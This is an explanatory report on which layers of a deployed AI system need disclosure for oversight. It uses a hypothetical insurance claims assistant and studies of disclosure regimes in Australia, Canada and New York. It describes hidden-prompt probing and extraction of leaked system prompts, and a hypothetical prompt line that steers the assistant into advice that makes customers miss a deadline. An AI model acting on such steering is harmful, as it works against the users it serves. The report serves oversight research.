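# Which parts of a deployed AI system must be disclosed for meaningful oversight

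## The layers of a deployed AI system and who controls them

AI transparency concerns what firms disclose about their AI products, to whom, and with what proof. Most recent disputes about it involve products built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. The model is only one part of such a product. The reply also depends on written instructions that the user never sees, a search through company files, filters that block certain content, and links to other software. Several firms may share control of these parts. A firm can therefore publish an accurate account of its model and still leave out the part that caused a bad answer.

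A deployed system is everything that shapes the answers a user gets, and a layer is a part of it that someone can change without changing the others. The developer is the firm that trains the model, the host runs the model on servers, and the deployer, which may be a company or a government agency, offers the finished product. One firm can fill all three roles. Oversight means that someone outside the team that runs a system can find out what it does and have it corrected.

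### One request through a claims assistant

A hypothetical home insurer has a claims assistant on its website. The insurer pays for access to a model that an outside developer trained and a separate cloud company hosts, and its software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). A customer whose kitchen has flooded asks the assistant, "A pipe burst on Tuesday. Does my policy cover it, and how long do I have to claim?"

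Her message is the one layer that she controls and can read in full, but the model may not receive everything she has typed. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the firm intends its models to behave, a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The software then drops older material, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. If the insurer's website works the same way, the model may no longer have a date that she gave forty messages ago.

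The insurer's software places a system prompt, a set of written instructions for the model, before her message. It might tell the model to discuss only home policies, avoid estimating payouts and refer complaints to a telephone line. Most system prompts seem to consist of working instructions like these. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, found far more operational detail than language about values or refusals. Leaked prompts are an unusual sample, but a matched comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves gave a similar result.

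An employee can rewrite the insurer's prompt in minutes, and the next customer gets the new version and sees no sign that it changed. Suppose a manager adds a line telling the model to recommend that customers wait for a plumber's report before claiming. Some customers will then miss the deadline, even though the model and its published test results have not changed. *AISPA* (2026) proposes auditing system prompts because a prompt with perverse incentives can make an otherwise well-behaved model act against its users' interests.

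The developer can also add instructions, and these outrank the insurer's. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages into requests that reach its models through the API, and that the firms building on the API may not know about them. *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes a routine example. Whenever a request gives Claude access to tools, the API automatically adds a system prompt that enables their use. For Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is 286 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

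The next layer is retrieval. The insurer's software searches the firm's own files for passages that match the question and pastes them into the request. Whoever maintains those files controls this layer, and an edit takes effect at the next search. Suppose the insurer's 2025 policies allowed 60 days to claim, its 2026 policies allow 30, and a clerk has replaced the old wording with the new. The model now receives the wrong terms for every customer who still holds a 2025 policy. Those customers could notice the error only if the assistant showed them its source.

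A router then picks the model that will answer. It may send short questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. The developer, the host or the insurer may run the router. Its rules can change at any time, and two customers who ask the same question can get answers from different models. Outsiders have little information about routing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine developers that sell API access and seven hosts, and found that none disclosed a request's route in their API responses.

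The chosen model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training. New weights take weeks or months to train, but a firm can switch between sets in moments. It does so through an alias, a name that can be pointed to a new snapshot, or fixed version of the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An insurer that had built on that name would have changed models repeatedly without editing its own code.

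The host controls numerical precision. To save memory and money, it can store each weight with fewer digits, a step called quantization, and the rounding can alter answers. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The hosting firm Together AI states that it serves the model in a four-bit format. Groq, another host, serves the same weights but does not state its precision.

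Safety filters, usually smaller models that classify text, check the customer's message and the model's draft answer. The developer, the host and the insurer can each run their own. Microsoft's Azure service applies by default a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same OpenAI model behaves differently depending on where a deployer rents it. If the customer mentions that her son got an electric shock from the wet floor, a filter for injuries might stop the exchange. She would see a refusal but could not tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

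The model may also call tools, which are programs that look something up or act on its behalf. The insurer's own tool might open a claim in its register. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the customer's application, as this one would, from tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. The insurer can change its register tool, but the developer decides on changes to the search tool.

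The system then tells the customer, "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes. You have 30 days to claim." The customer actually has 60 days. The error came from the clerk's replacement file, but a small model that misread the right file, or a careless line in the prompt, would have produced the same answer. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might show which of these caused the error. OpenAI sometimes gives users and API customers a summary of this reasoning but withholds the full text, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's own policies and partly for competitive reasons.

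### The prompt stack

At several of these steps, different firms give the model instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) uses the term "prompt stack" for these layers of natural-language instructions, which have different degrees of authority. The party writing one layer may not see the others.

OpenAI's version has five levels. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by a user's age. The third level is instructions from the API customer, whom OpenAI calls the "developer" (the insurer in the example), and the fourth is the user's requests. The fifth is guidelines, which are defaults on matters such as tone that context alone can override. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, or the later one if they rank equally.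 Text from tools or quoted documents has no authority, so the model should treat the sentence "approve this claim" in a retrieved file only as information. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully behave this way.

The customer sees her own message, and the insurer sees that message and its own prompt. The developer knows its own rules but may not see the insurer's, especially when another company hosts the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, depending on the supply chain, no single party may be well placed to understand the complete set. Even a full transcript of the model's input would not show every rule, because developers also train their most basic rules into the weights.

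Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes sending the request "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through the API, with no system prompt of his own. The model returned the correct date, 15 August 2025, which it could not have learned in training. When he repeated the request with a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so both his prompt and the hidden one had taken effect.

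Another user extracted what looked like the hidden text, which set the desired length of answers at 3 on a scale of 10 and told the model to defer to the API customer on length. Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it accurate, since similar text had leaked before. In a later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user quoted a longer version for GPT-5.2 that also prescribed a warm and direct tone. OpenAI has not confirmed that text either. If the text is accurate, the insurer could override the default by asking for full explanations. An insurer that did not think to ask would give customers shorter accounts of their policy exclusions than it intended, because of an instruction it had never seen.

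The position of an instruction in the stack can matter as much as its wording. In a 2025 experiment, Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic facts, covering 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Every model produced more biased descriptions of people when the fact was in the system prompt, and the gap was larger in larger models. When the models ranked people for resources, placing the fact in the system prompt could also move the rankings further from the baseline. An insurer's claims assistant might therefore treat a customer differently depending on whether the insurer's software put her disability in the system prompt or she mentioned it herself. The researchers could vary only the deployer's part of the stack, because they had no access to the developers' own prompts. Whatever those prompts contained was present in every test.

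### Sorting the changes

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes firms make after release into three groups. Model-layer changes alter the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization. System-layer changes affect what surrounds the model: system prompts, filters, retrieval, tool access, routing, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. Surface-layer changes are differences between the ways of accessing a system, as when a developer's chatbot behaves differently from its API or the software swaps models mid-session.

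The scheme sorts changes by what is changed, which does not always match who makes the change. Quantization counts as a model-layer change, although the host often decides on it. The clerk's file and the developer's hidden prompt both belong to the system layer, but different firms are responsible for them. The scheme does make one mismatch in the rules visible, which is that most governance frameworks attach their duties to the model while many changes happen around it. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update when it materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. Researchers have measured such drift in several commercial services.

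Firms draw the same boundary when they describe their own documents. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers that matter. The instructions a model receives also depend on where it is used. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for the firm's own Claude apps, which applies to some chats with web search switched off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish there. Its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so an insurer that built its own product on Claude would learn nothing from the page about that product's instructions.

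A fourth group, which Abraham and Bucknall leave out because it precedes release, consists of the training data, any base model the developer started from, and the software that trains and runs the model. The insurer inherits these choices and may not know who made them, but they still affect the customer. For example, Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data, so an assistant built on that model could use an insurance rule from July only if retrieval, a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

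### Who could receive the information

Users have the most direct interest in disclosure. The flooded customer needs to know that the assistant follows her insurer's instructions and where the 30-day figure came from, so that she can contest it. Few users would read a router's settings. The insurer, as the deployer, needs to know what the hidden prompt above its own contains, which snapshot is behind an alias, and the precision of the weights. It currently knows none of these, and it can hardly vouch for an assistant whose parts change without notice.

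Independent auditors can examine material that a firm would not show the public. *AISPA* proposes that firms submit their system prompts for audit before release. Auditors would check the prompts for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness, then issue a certificate or a report with corrections. Regulators can compel firms to disclose material that auditors can only request. In their study of prompt governance, Neumann and colleagues observe that regulators have taken a particular interest in system prompts because people without technical training can read them, but warn that control over the text does not guarantee control over the system's behaviour. Courts become involved only after a dispute has arisen. If the customer sues, the judge needs the configuration from the day she asked her question, and the insurer's current prompt may be poor evidence of it.

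The public includes journalists, researchers and hobbyists. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes an automated daily job that collects the prompts Anthropic publishes and records every change. The record shows that some prompts were revised without a new model name, including the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt in January 2026, three months after the original.

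How useful information about a system is to any recipient depends on whether it is disclosed, bound to the running system, and verifiable. A disclosure is a statement or document about a system that a firm gives to someone outside the firm. Binding is a checkable link between a disclosure and the exact version of the system now running. A disclosure is verifiable if its recipient can test whether it is true without trusting the firm. The insurer makes a disclosure when it gives the regulator its system prompt. A log that ties each conversation to the exact prompt used would bind the disclosure, but the regulator could verify that link only if the insurer had no way to rewrite the log.

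For the claims assistant, the layers compare as follows. The times are rough.

| Layer | Who controls it | Speed of change | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, base model, software | Developer and its suppliers | Months for data and base model, days for software | Low, unless the developer names its sources |
| Weights | Developer | Months to train, moments to re-point an alias | Good with a fixed snapshot name, poor behind an alias |
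| Numerical precision | Host | Hours | Low; Together AI is an exception |
| Developer's instructions | Developer | Minutes for prompts, months for rules in the weights | Low; leaks and tests such as Willison's |
| Insurer's system prompt | Insurer | Minutes | None for the customer |
| Retrieved documents | Insurer | The next search | Only if the assistant shows its sources |
| Router | Developer, host or insurer | Minutes, and it can vary by request | None in the API responses that Abraham and Bucknall examined |
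| Safety filters | Developer, host and insurer, separately | Minutes | The refusal is visible, its cause is not |
| Tools | Insurer for its own, developer for those on its servers | Hours to days | Partial: the customer sees a new claim, not the steps behind it |
| Website or app | Insurer | Each new release | The screen is visible, dropped messages are not |
| User's message | Customer | Each message | Full for the customer |

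## What meaningful oversight requires of a disclosure

Suppose the home insurer published its assistant's system prompt tomorrow. The customer with the flooded kitchen would be no better off until someone found the prompt, saw that the line about waiting for a plumber's report makes people miss the claims deadline, and got the insurer to remove it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain or justify its conduct to a forum, which could be a court, a regulator or the public. A disclosure gives the forum information. It leads to accountability only if:

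1. someone outside the firm receives the information;
2. that person understands it well enough to judge what the firm is doing;
3. that person can act on the judgement, for instance by complaining, suing, refusing to buy or imposing a penalty; and
4. the firm changes the system as a result.

Research on AI disclosures has so far focused mostly on whether people receive the information and can understand it, and much less on what happens afterwards.

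### The case for disclosure

*AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026) was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. It argues that Congress should require large developers to publish how they intend their models to behave, which risks they have identified, how the models performed in tests, and what went wrong after release. The government would not decide what the models' values should be. The paper's opening example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew America's Founding Fathers as black women. Google apologised and replaced the model within three weeks. The paper argues that people caught the problem only because the pictures contradicted basic history, and that a slant in answers about public policy would be harder to spot because there is no agreed record to compare them with.

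They expect disclosure to work through consumer choice and the courts. Customers who learn that a company steers its model towards a political aim can switch to another model. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and other developers' published accounts of their safeguards are evidence of what that care looks like. A firm that knows this has a reason to improve its safeguards before anyone sues. This approach does not require a regulator to choose a technical standard, which may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

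Burtell and Mahmood's main example for the courts is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit over his death, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and did nothing more. The public learned this only because the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it. Burtell and Mahmood argue that disclosure rules could reveal such facts earlier, but the case supports some of their proposals better than others. The flags came from monitoring software around the model, so even a complete and accurate specification of the model's intended behaviour would not have included them. An incident report would have included them only if OpenAI had regarded its own inaction as an incident.

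Disclosure needs far fewer readers to work through the courts than through the market. One lawyer who understands a safety plan can bring a case, whereas a company may not notice lost customers until thousands have left. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages candour. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who fully describes its training data may invite copyright or privacy claims that cost more than the penalty for a vague description. And if every developer publishes weak safeguards, a court that compares them will find that weak safeguards are normal.

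### Older doubts

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 targeted transparency policies from fields other than AI. These policies require organisations to publish particular facts to achieve a particular public aim. According to the book, they often fail or backfire because the information is poor or firms find loopholes. The policies that work give people information that changes their behaviour, which gives firms a reason to change theirs. On this account, disclosure can work only if its designers start from a particular user and a decision that user faces.

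*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that most people neither understand the flood of required information nor find it useful. In US home lending, a standard example, borrowers face some 50 different disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory loans.

A good reply to the complaint about overload is that most people do not have to read the disclosures themselves. Burtell and Mahmood expect child-safety groups to turn test results into guidance for parents, as they already do with film ratings, and Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits. This reply depends on these groups existing, having the necessary skills, and getting enough detail to work with.

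In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that looking inside an algorithm is not the same as understanding it, even for a skilled reader. To hold a system to account, an overseer has to know how the whole system works, including the people and institutions around the code. The insurer's customer could read the entire system prompt and still not learn that the wrong answer she received came from a file a clerk had replaced. Ananny and Crawford also warn that transparency achieves little when the people looking have no power over the people in charge.

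In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing more information does little to prevent deception. It can even make matters worse, because people may write blandly or evasively when they know the public will read their words. To trust someone sensibly, a reader needs some way to check their claims.

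### Finding the disclosure

Since February 2025, an Australian policy has required most federal departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement on their websites. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether an interested member of the public could find these statements. About six months after the deadline, they ran repeated Google searches using code, then searched individual agencies' websites. They found 110 statements. Very few were linked from the site's main menu, as the government recommends. They found no statement for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover.

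The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, told the researchers that the policy covered 92 bodies and that all of them complied. Its list had no links and included a health agency that, according to the government's own directory, closed in 2014. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) notes that the Digital Transformation Agency considers the 30 bodies without statements out of scope, so the missing statements are not proven breaches. But if three specialists could not work out which bodies the policy covers, an ordinary citizen who finds no statement cannot tell whether an agency has broken the rule or never had to follow it.

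Canada has a central register, so people don't have to search agency by agency. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first edition, published in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, though some of the others may use no AI. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa, study and work permit applications, does not appear under that name, so an applicant who searched for it would find nothing. The researchers could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it as something else.

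Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated tool they use for hiring or promotion, publish the results, and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law leaves employers substantial discretion over whether their tool falls under it, so an outsider can't tell whether the more than 95% of employers without a report have no such tool, have decided that their tool does not count, or are ignoring the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

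The city's enforcers had the same trouble. According to the New York State Comptroller's account of his audit, carried by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the responsible department struggled to identify violations, particularly when employers had not disclosed that they used AI or had not posted audits, because it relied on those disclosures to find violations. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers, reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies, while the department had found one at the same companies. The city's own use of AI raises a similar problem, since the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they have, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

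### Reading it

Weatherall and colleagues checked the Australian statements against the government's list of required contents and found that an agency could meet every requirement and still tell the public almost nothing, which they call "literal compliance". The government's standard asks agencies to classify any use in which people may deal with AI directly, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". The Treasury wrote, in almost the same words, that it has no such uses "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that AI affects people but not significantly, or that AI affects them significantly and a human checks the result.

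Nineteen of the 110 statements repeat or paraphrase the standard in this way. The researchers blame the standard, which merges several questions into one, and recommend asking each separately. The agencies are responsible for other faults. Fourteen statements do not mention human oversight, and half of those come from agencies that use AI. In five cases the researchers could not tell whether the agency was using AI. IP Australia showed that a clear answer is possible by explaining that a fully automated tool for checking trade marks deals directly with the public.

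Asking vendors better questions does not always produce adequate disclosures. The GovAI Coalition, a group of over 600 US public-sector organisations (unrelated to the Centre for the Governance of AI, also known as GovAI), gives vendors a form with 23 open questions about their AI products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with expertise in evaluating AI scored 39 completed forms, known as FactSheets, on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose, for which 16 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

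Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance. Vendors that gave numbers rarely described the test behind them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a city could interpret only if it knew what questions the vendor had asked and whether its own residents ask similar ones. The reviewers were specialists, so these findings reflect missing information rather than the public's lack of expertise.

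The interviews suggest why. The Coalition publishes completed forms, and vendors assume that anything they tell a government agency could become public, because competitors can request it under freedom-of-information laws. One vendor called the company's methods "our edge" and would not put them on the form. Others saw the form as free advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. This is close to the evasive writing that O'Neill predicted. Other vendors could not say what was in the training data because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4.

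Canada's register mostly omits how people use the systems it lists. About 86% of these systems are for government staff, so their effect on the public depends on what the staff do with them. Yet the entries rarely explain how officials learn to use a system, when they may overrule it, or how often it is wrong, and 24.4% do not specify what data the system uses. One border agency tool searches 28 banks of personal information and ranks possible matches so that officers can identify high-risk travellers. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers treat a match, so a traveller cannot know whether a match requires a search or only informs the officer's decision.

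Das and colleagues studied only the text of the register, so their findings do not cover any detailed rules that border officers may have but the register omits. They did not calculate how consistently different coders would have classified the entries. The government's stated purposes for the register also included reducing duplication between departments. A list of names, vendors and technical capabilities serves that purpose well but is of little use to the traveller.

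### Acting on it

Disclosure sometimes changes a firm's behaviour. Burtell and Mahmood recount that in August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters an internal Meta document of about 200 pages of rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. This disclosure worked because a journalist received the document, understood it, and could embarrass the company by publishing it. But the document was leaked. If Meta had been obliged to publish its rules, it might have dropped this one before anyone saw it, or kept it and left it out of the public version.

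Buyers of AI products also have some power because they can walk away. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies got the most from the FactSheets when they treated vague answers as a reason to ask more questions. An agency official recalled that one vendor answered openly because it felt safe in the relationship and did not suspect a trap. The researchers conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as evidence of quality, and advise the Coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. A private conversation may produce more candour than a public form, but it leaves out the residents who will deal with the product.

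People affected by AI systems usually have less information and fewer ways to act on it. The Australian policy carries no penalty, and courts there are reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a statute. Seven agencies wrote that they had an official accountable for AI but gave no further information about that person, so a citizen with a complaint would not know whom to contact. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a joint study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, which concluded that job seekers in New York cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

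Even a job seeker who finds an audit may learn little from it. The audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the proportion of each group that scores above the median. An earlier version of the rules compared average scores. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither the median nor the average measure can reliably detect bias, because each ignores most of the distribution of scores.

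Suppose a tool scores ten men and ten women. Five of the men get 90 and five get 20, while five of the women get 70 and five get 40. Both groups average 55. The median of all twenty scores is also 55, halfway between 40 and 70, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, a perfect result. If the employer interviews the five highest scorers, all five are men, but a woman who reads the published audit would see no reason to complain.

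The Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and the law firm expects the criticism to increase pressure on the department. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. None of the research described here on New York, Australia or Canada measured whether a disclosure led anyone to change an AI system. The evidence that disclosure leads to such changes comes mostly from individual cases like Meta's so far.

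### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues sort the failures of rules on training data into three gaps. The specification gap is between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires firms to disclose. The enforcement gap is between what firms must disclose and what they actually disclose. The impact gap is between a disclosure and any real change in what developers do or what the public understands.

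Food labels are a relevant example of how disclosure is enforced, because advocates of AI disclosure often ask for "nutrition facts" for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry, both stopped using random sampling to check labels, which in effect left the job to the food companies. Both agencies employ many scientists and were checking something a laboratory can measure, while agencies that oversee AI have few experts and must check something much harder to measure.

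The impact gap has several causes besides confused readers. Consumers can punish a developer only if a better one exists. If every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no alternative. Firms can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When US law required food companies to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise list thousands of data sources in no particular order.

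A disclosure can fail because of the specification gap even when everyone has found, believed and understood it. Google acknowledges in its training data summary, published under a California law, that its datasets may include copyrighted material. A novelist can read and believe that statement and still not know whether Google used her book.

### Levels of data transparency

To show what the novelist would need, Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into levels. Level 1 consists of documents about the data. Level 1a describes the contents: the dataset's size and sources, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. Level 1b describes the supply chain, including how the developer collected the data, under what licences, who labelled it, and what they were paid.

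Level 2 gives access to the data itself. At level 2a, membership access, an outsider submits a document and gets a yes or no answer on whether it is in the training data. Level 2b gives access to part of the data, such as a sample, and level 2c to all of it. The table, adapted from the same source, matches aims to levels.

| What the overseer wants to know | Least disclosure that would answer it | Whether the overseer could check the answer |
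|---|---|---|
| Does the training data contain personal information at all? | 1a and 1b | With difficulty: a regulator may need the data itself, or complaints from people whose details the model has revealed |
| Does it contain my name or likeness? | 2a | Only in part: the model may reveal the information, but if it does not, that proves nothing |
| Does it contain my copyrighted work? | 2a | Only with access to the actual training data |
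| Does it represent the population the system will serve? | 2b, if the sample is large and random, or 2c | Yes, if the developer has handed over what it really used |
| Does it contain the questions later used to test the model? | 2a | In part, from how the model behaves on the test |
| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | 1b | Consumers currently have no means of checking |

The policies that Shen and colleagues examined mostly require level 1 information, and none requires membership access. Level 1 information is enough for a regulator who wants to know in general terms what a developer did, but not for someone who wants to know whether the developer used her book or photograph. Answering membership queries is expensive and may reveal how a developer trains its models, so the researchers hope for technical methods that would let people test a model for traces of their data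 without seeing the training data.

Some questions cannot be answered by any level of data disclosure. For example, an overseer could not determine from the full dataset whether an assistant discriminates. A representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an assistant to treat people fairly. Developers can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training, and that choice is part of the training method, which data disclosures do not generally cover.

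Other layers allow a similar range of disclosure. The insurer could give a regulator a summary of its system prompt, answer yes-or-no questions about it, or hand over the full text. A summary might read "the prompt includes guidance on preparing a claim", which is true but conceals the advice to wait for a plumber. A yes-or-no answer would reveal that advice only to a regulator who already suspected it and asked. Someone looking for problems nobody has thought of needs the full text.

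### A four-part test

Before anyone demands a disclosure, four things should be clear:

- the question that the overseer is trying to answer;
- the layer of the deployed system, and the level of detail, that would answer it;
- the people who must see that layer;
- what those people can then do.

The question has to come first because the other parts depend on it, and it has to be specific. A question like "Is AI used responsibly?" is likely to get the sort of reply that the Treasury gave. Even with a good question, it is easy to choose the wrong layer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules do not specify whether a bias audit should cover the hiring tool alone, the employer's whole decision process, or some part of it. An employer can combine a fair tool with an unfair cut-off, or ignore an unfair tool, so the choice of layer can reverse the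 audit's result.

What a firm will reveal in a layer also depends on who can see it. The FactSheet vendors held back partly because competitors could read their answers, and some of them would presumably have told a city's auditor more in confidence. An individual may have the strongest interest in a fact but no means of using it, while a regulator who could use it might never think to ask.

The following table applies the test to some of the cases above. The last column lists what each overseer would need to be able to do, which current law does not always allow.

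| Question | Layer and detail | Who must see it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the 30-day deadline come from? | The retrieved passage, with its date | The customer | Contest the answer with the insurer |
| Does the assistant discourage people from claiming? | Full text of the insurer's system prompt | The insurance regulator or an auditor | Order the insurer to change it |
| Did Google train on my novel? | Training data, with membership access | The author | Seek payment or sue |
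| Does this hiring tool keep women out of the interviews? | All the scores, and the cut-off that the employer used | An independent auditor and the city | Penalise the employer or stop the use of the tool |
| What happens after a filter flags a message about self-harm? | Monitoring rules and records of what the firm did | A regulator with clinical advisers | Require the firm to intervene |
| Did a computer match lead to my search at the border? | The match, and the instructions that officers follow | The traveller's lawyer or a review body | Challenge the search |

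Some rows require less disclosure than campaigners usually request. The customer needs one passage and its date, and the insurer could show her that without publishing anything about its model. In the self-harm case, the relevant records contain private conversations, so they cannot be disclosed to the public. Sometimes the obstacle is in the last column. If an Australian citizen has no remedy when an agency ignores its transparency policy, a more informative statement will not give them one, and the government would have to create it by law.

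Whether a layer needs to be disclosed can also depend on the overseer. A list of the thresholds in the insurer's router would probably not answer any of the flooded customer's questions, but an auditor could use it with a sample of past requests to check whether people who write in poor English get the cheaper model more often.

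## What publishing a system prompt shows, and what it does not

Under the four-part test, a regulator who wants to know whether the claims assistant discourages people from filing claims needs the full text of the insurer's system prompt. The prompt is plain text, so it is easy to hand over, and Anthropic and xAI (the developer of the Grok chatbot) already publish some of theirs. It is less clear what the regulator could conclude from it about the assistant's behavior.

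### Prompts and specifications

The model receives a system prompt as text in each conversation. The developer uses a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to train the model and judge the results, but the model may never receive the specification as text.

If a firm runs a different system prompt from the one it published, the publication is false, and outsiders will struggle to find out. A model specification sets a target for the model's behavior, so the developer has missed its own target when the model breaks one of the rules. Anyone with access to the model can show this by asking it questions.

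Suppose the developer's specification has a rule against misleading users, while the insurer's prompt still has the line about waiting for a plumber. A regulator who read only the specification would expect honest advice about the deadline. If she read only the insurer's prompt, she would find the harmful line but not know whether a developer rule overrides it. She therefore needs both documents, which come from different firms.

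In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The index scores system prompts and model specifications separately. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, instead includes the system prompt in the specification, along with the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse.

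### Who publishes, and what they leave out

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found published system prompts from Anthropic and xAI but none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so anyone who hosts one of those models can write its prompt, but neither firm disclosed the prompt it uses in its own service. The institute checked eight firms again that November, and Anthropic and xAI were still the only ones publishing their prompts.

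Little had changed by late 2026. The *AI Safety Index*, which uses evidence up to 3 June, lists published prompts among the strengths of only one company, Anthropic. In September Anthropic was still publishing its prompts, and xAI still had a public repository of Grok prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, though a repository can stay public after its contents go out of date. Publishing prompts also does little to raise a firm's overall marks. Prompts are one of ten indicators in the information-sharing category, where xAI got a D in the 2026 index and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−.

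The table combines the November 2025 check with later findings.

| Firm | What it publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, with earlier versions | Tool descriptions, instructions for particular features, prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and the Explain feature, plus text it adds to API requests | Persona prompts, and at least one instruction that was live in July 2025 |
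| OpenAI | A behaviour specification | The prompts of its products |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No prompts | The prompts of every service they run |

xAI's text for API requests is unusual. An insurer that built its assistant on Grok could read what xAI puts above the insurer's own prompt, which an insurer using GPT-5 cannot do.

What Anthropic leaves out of a published prompt can mislead even a careful reader. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model that it could use a tool called end_conversation to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, does not mention the tool, so a reader comparing the two could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had removed it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model said it should try several times to redirect the conversation, give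 a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. It added that these rules come from an unpublished block of text that follows the core prompt. The only evidence for this block is the model's own account, which it may have invented, but such a block would explain how the model knew about the tool.

Deployers such as the insurer rarely publish their prompts at all. Most of what outsiders know about deployers' prompts comes from leaks.

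### The case for publication

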